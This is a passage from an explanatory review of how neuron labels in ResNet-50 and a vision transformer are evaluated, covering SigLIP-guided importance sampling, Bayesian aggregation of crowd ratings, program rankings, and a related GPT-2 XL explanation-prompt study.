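*q*(*x*) = 0.8 × *q*SigLIP(*x*) + 0.2 × *p*(*x*)

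Because a fifth of the sample is drawn at random, any image can be included, even one in which SigLIP misses the concept. In the example, if SigLIP were right about every photograph, about 144 of the 180 images would show the concept and 36 would not. Each of the 144 would count as about 1/800 of an ordinary image, and each of the 36 as about five ordinary images.

According to *Beyond Top Activations*, choosing images using both SigLIP and the unit's activations reaches the same accuracy as random sampling with about 13 times fewer images. The gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. SigLIP recognised the concept almost perfectly for about half of the 2,048 test units, and for these the average error in the correlation fell from 68% of its true value to 9%. For the 217 units whose concepts it could barely recognise, the error hardly changed, from 27.1% to 26.8%. Choosing images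 by activations alone worked much better than random sampling but not as well as using both.

Importance sampling can still miss the perched birds that would show that "bird" is too broad for the unit that responds only to flying ones. If the unit's activation is zero for everything else, a perched bird contributes very little to the correlation, so the procedure rarely selects one. A sample of 180 images has about a 16% chance of including at least one of the 50 perched birds, the same as with random sampling. The problem is smaller for units whose activations vary across ordinary images. If a perched bird put the unit one standard deviation below its average and a flying bird put it five above, perched birds would be a fifth as likely to be selected as flying ones, and the raters would see many of both.

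### When most of the selections are wrong

The researchers hired Mechanical Turk workers who were based in the United States and had more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Workers earned five cents for each set of 15 photographs, which took about 15 seconds. The researchers estimate that a worker's answer about a single photograph is wrong about 23% of the time.

If 10 of 1,000 images show a concept, a rater with this error rate would correctly select about 8 of them and wrongly select about 228 of the other 990. Even if the label predicted the unit's activations perfectly, the correlation between those activations and the rater's answers would be only 0.13. With the same error rate, the correlation would be 0.54 if half of the images showed the concept.

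Adding raters raises the correlation, but slowly. If three raters make independent mistakes, their majority vote is wrong about 13% of the time. It would select about 9 of the 10 correct images and 133 wrong ones, for a correlation of 0.21. Using the share of raters who say yes instead, as in Oikarinen and colleagues' framework, gives a correlation of 0.22.

A majority vote treats two yeses out of three the same as three out of three, although the unanimous answer is much stronger evidence. The researchers' alternative, Bayesian Rating Aggregation, calculates the probability that the concept is present given all the answers:

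*P*(present | answers) = *π* × *P*(answers | present) / [*π* × *P*(answers | present) + (1 − *π*) × *P*(answers | absent)]

The prior, *π*, is the probability that the image shows the concept before anyone has looked at it. With an error rate of 23%, three yeses have a probability of 0.77³ if the concept is present and 0.23³ if it is absent. The prior can be the same for every image, in which case the researchers set it to 5%, or it can be SigLIP's estimate for that particular image. The probabilities for three raters are:

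| Raters who say yes | Prior of 5% | Prior of 0.1% | Prior of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 66% | 4% | 99.7% |
| 2 of 3 | 15% | 0.3% | 97% |
| 1 of 3 | 1.5% | 0.03% | 73% |
| 0 of 3 | 0.1% | below 0.01% | 19% |

In the example with 10 true cases in 1,000, the 5% prior raises the perfect label's correlation to about 0.35. This is clearly better than majority voting achieves from the same raters' answers, but it is still far below 1.

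The last two columns show how strongly SigLIP's estimate can affect the result. When SigLIP assigns a concept a probability near zero, the result barely changes even if all three raters see the concept. When the probability is fairly high, the result stays above one half even if two of the three raters don't see it.

The formula also assumes that raters make mistakes independently and at the same rate on every image. If an unfamiliar word misleads all three in the same way, the formula counts their agreement as strong evidence. The researchers tried letting the error rate differ between images, which is more realistic, but it worked slightly worse. They aren't certain why, but suggest that even nine ratings may be too few to estimate an image's error rate.

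The researchers tested the whole procedure on ten ResNet-50 units. For each unit, nine workers judged each of 600 images. The concepts were ImageNet classes, so the right answers were known, apart from some errors in ImageNet. Agreement among the workers was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three of the researchers did part of the same task and reached 0.77, which means that much of the disagreement came from the workers rather than from ambiguous photographs.

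In the main study, agreement fell to 0.27 for one network and 0.19 for the other. The researchers had picked fairly unambiguous classes for the test, whereas the main study included labels such as MAIA's "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't describe anything visible in a photograph. The real error rate was therefore probably above 23%, but the size of the difference is uncertain because this kind of agreement score also tends to fall when few images show the concept.

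### Which labels predicted best

The main study covered 100 random units from the last group of layers in ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of ViT-B-16, a vision transformer. Five programs each labelled every unit, producing 1,000 labels. Three raters judged 180 images for each label, for a total of 540,000 judgments costing $2,160. The researchers estimate that random sampling and majority voting would have cost about $90,000 for the same accuracy. Based on their test on ten units, they expected a single label's score to be off by about 20% of its true value with SigLIP's prior and 25% with the 5% prior.

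These are the average correlations over both networks:

| Program | SigLIP's prior | Same 5% prior for every image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| MAIA | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The researchers think Linear Explanations won because it was the only one of the five programs that chose its labels to fit the entire range of activations. Longer labels don't explain the win, since it had to use a single concept here.

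MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use language models and can write any phrase as a label, yet they did no better than programs that pick labels from a list. The researchers say this is because the labels vary in quality and are often too specific to cover the weaker activations. MAIA wrote the best label for one ResNet-50 unit, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but for other units it missed the concept or gave no usable answer.

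The first reason fits the "black cat" problem well, but the study doesn't test it. A test would require comparing each label with a broader version of itself, or checking whether the labels fail mainly on moderate activations. Labels that are simply wrong would lower the average too.

The scores are low overall, partly because rater noise would lower the score of even a perfect label. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because several units in the vision transformer had labels with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to Alpine ibex and mountain goats. No ResNet-50 unit had a very high score. The researchers suggest that ResNet-50 units respond to more images and to more unrelated things. One, for example, activates for both trains and invertebrates.

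### How much of the result comes from SigLIP

Almost every stage of the study involved SigLIP. The researchers used it to choose the five programs from a longer list, select the images and supply the prior. It had also helped build the winning labels.

SigLIP's role in selecting images is the least worrying, because the weights correct for it on average. Its role in choosing the programs matters more for those that dropped out. MILAN and Network Dissection scored poorly with SigLIP as simulator, so no human rater in this study saw their labels, and the study doesn't show whether people would have disagreed with those scores.

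The prior could affect the ranking directly. With SigLIP's prior, Linear Explanations leads CLIP-Dissect by 0.045 on ResNet-50 and 0.088 on the vision transformer. With the 5% prior, those leads shrink to 0.024 and 0.008, and neither is statistically significant (*p* = 0.06 and *p* = 0.43). Its lead over the other three programs remains significant in both networks. Some of the published *p*-values don't quite match the published averages and standard errors, but the 0.008 lead is less than half its standard error, so it isn't evidence that Linear Explanations was better on the vision transformer with the 5% prior.

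The results for the vision transformer show the influence of the prior more clearly. The column for SigLIP alone comes from the automated test that the researchers ran first, which covered all the units for most programs.

| Program | SigLIP alone | Raters with SigLIP's prior | Raters with the 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.297 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.185 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
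| MAIA | 0.150 | 0.126 | 0.056 |
| INVERT | 0.134 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.105 | 0.090 | 0.069 |

Human ratings combined with SigLIP's prior rank the programs in the same order as SigLIP alone. With the 5% prior, the order of the last three programs reverses, although the gaps between them are too small to mean much. The agreement between the first two columns is therefore poor evidence that people independently confirmed SigLIP's ranking.

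The prior did not necessarily make the results worse. Rater noise lowers every score, and a good prior would also raise scores by removing some of that noise. The effect would be largest for labels that name rare things, so Linear Explanations could have gained the most even from an unbiased prior. The study can't separate this effect from a shared bias. Repeating the analysis with SigLIP 2 as the prior gave almost the same averages, but SigLIP 2 is a newer model of the same family and may well make the same mistakes.

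A test without human raters, which Bai and colleagues introduced with Describe-and-Dissect, gives the ranking better support. For each class the network was never trained on, a program picks the ResNet-50 unit whose label is closest in meaning to the class name, then measures how well that unit's activation separates images of the class from other images. Linear Explanations had the highest average AUC on all three collections of new classes. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect was 0.024 and 0.019 on two of them but only 0.001 on the third. Describe-and-Dissect did worst on two of the three.

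### When the program is more accurate than the raters

In the validation test on ten units, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per label without its help. It was also about as accurate as 100 human ratings combined with its own prior. The researchers draw this practical advice from the comparison:

| Ratings per label | Cost per label | Most accurate choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | below $0.40 | SigLIP alone |
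| 100 to 1,000 | $0.40 to $4 | Human ratings with SigLIP's prior |
| More than 1,000 | above $4 | Human ratings with the same prior for every image |

The main study collected 540 ratings per label, which puts it in the middle row. By this measure, its results with the 5% prior are less accurate than SigLIP alone would have been. They are still useful for checking whether SigLIP's prior drives the ranking.

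These thresholds probably overstate how well SigLIP compares with human raters. They come from ten units labeled with ImageNet class names, which refer to the kind of familiar objects that vision-language models handle best. For a label such as "spider web", with images of spiders without webs and webs without spiders, people might outperform SigLIP after far fewer ratings. For "leporid", both might fail, and more ratings from people who don't know the word wouldn't help.

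The researchers still call human evaluation the gold standard, but they put SigLIP's error when used alone at only about 15% above their study's. That is a small advantage for $2,160. A researcher with little money might do better to spend it on the labels where SigLIP's estimates are most doubtful.

### Does the order of the programs reverse?

Only two programs, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect, appear in both this study and Bai and colleagues' earlier rating study. In the earlier study, which used only top-activating images, workers rated Describe-and-Dissect's labels about half a point higher than CLIP-Dissect's.

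That advantage disappears when raters mark images from the whole range. On ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect scores 0.136 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.118 with SigLIP's prior, but with the 5% prior the scores are 0.102 and 0.101. On the vision transformer, CLIP-Dissect is ahead with either prior, and clearly ahead with SigLIP's. The new study shows that a preference of half a point on a five-point scale need not correspond to any advantage in predicting activations, though it does not establish that the order reverses.

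Other evidence makes even a partial reversal uncertain. In the automated test with SigLIP, CLIP-Dissect's labels for ResNet-50 scored 0.190 and Describe-and-Dissect's scored 0.153, but *LINE* had found the opposite order with the same kind of test on four convolutional networks. Top-image ratings do get some comparisons right. Bai and colleagues' workers also rated CLIP-Dissect above MILAN and Network Dissection, and the three programs rank in a similar order in the SigLIP test, with CLIP-Dissect well ahead.

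The two human studies differ in several ways that could affect the result:

- Bai and colleagues tested 1,000 units from two networks. The newer study tested 200, all from late layers, and half of them came from a vision transformer.
- Describe-and-Dissect originally used GPT-3.5 to summarise captions, and the newer study replaced it with a version of Llama 3.1. The researchers argue that this did no harm, because Bai and colleagues had found an older Llama model better than GPT-3.5 at the task.
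- Both studies used three Mechanical Turk workers per label. Bai and colleagues dropped answers that contradicted themselves, while the newer study kept noisy answers and corrected for them statistically.
- Bai and colleagues' workers saw four labels side by side and judged how well each described the whole set of images. The newer study's workers saw one label at a time and judged each image separately.

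The last difference matters most for explaining misleading ratings. The newer task changes both the images and the question, so Describe-and-Dissect could have lost its advantage for either reason. Its labels may fit the top ten images better and the rest worse, which the old task could not have shown. Or workers in the old task may have preferred its fluent phrases when comparing them directly with CLIP-Dissect's shorter ones, which would be a bias in the raters. Asking the old question about images from the whole range would help to separate these explanations, as would having workers mark each of the top ten images for the concept.

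The 23% error rate doesn't settle this either, because it shows only that people often misjudge whether a concept is in a photograph. A bias towards plausible labels would be a different fault, such as seeing a concept more readily because the label seems to fit the other pictures on the screen. The error model couldn't detect that pattern because it uses the same rate for wrong yeses and wrong noes.

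### Ratings and simulation on the same labels

Giving the same labels to human raters and to a simulator allows a cleaner comparison. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) did this for neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. They tested whether a language model writes better explanations when the evidence is easier to read. The original prompt, from Bills and colleagues, lists every word or piece of a word next to its activation. The four alternatives show ordinary text and either list the strongly activating words after it, bracket them, or do both, with or without activation values.

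Five of the researchers did the rating, because they thought the task required too much attention and expertise for crowd workers. Each rated explanations for one neuron from each of the 48 layers, chosen at random from neurons that already had fairly good explanations. For each neuron, they looked at its activations, rated five explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them, and picked the best. GPT-3.5 was the simulator, and the simulation scores below are for a larger random sample of the same kind of neuron.

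| Prompt | GPT-3.5 explanations: simulation | GPT-3.5 explanations: rating | GPT-4 explanations: simulation | GPT-4 explanations: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.242 | 3.49 | 0.228 | 4.37 |
| List of words | 0.293 | 4.31 | 0.225 | 4.40 |
| Brackets | 0.260 | 4.05 | 0.224 | 4.27 |
| Brackets and list | 0.283 | 4.20 | 0.217 | 4.35 |
| Brackets, list and values | 0.279 | 3.84 | 0.222 | 4.31 |

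When GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, human ratings and simulation gave nearly the same ranking of the prompts, with only the third and fourth swapped. When GPT-4 wrote them, the rankings differed more, but the differences between prompts were too small to be reliable in either test. So careful human raters can identify a better prompt, at least when the differences between prompts are large enough.

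For every prompt, raters scored GPT-4's explanations higher on average than GPT-3.5's, by almost a whole point with the original prompt, but GPT-4's simulation scores were lower. This looks like a gain in plausibility without a gain in faithfulness. However, raters compared five explanations from the same model at a time, so they may have used the scale differently for each model. On neurons that Lee and colleagues chose without regard to earlier scores, GPT-4's explanations scored about 0.01 higher on average in simulation than GPT-3.5's, so the evidence for a conflict between plausibility and faithfulness is mixed.

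Vision researchers don't seem to have published an equivalent study, with the same labels rated against top-activating images and tested across the whole range of activations, although one may exist. At six cents a task, having three workers rate each of the 1,000 labels in *Beyond Top Activations* against its unit's top images would have cost only about $180.
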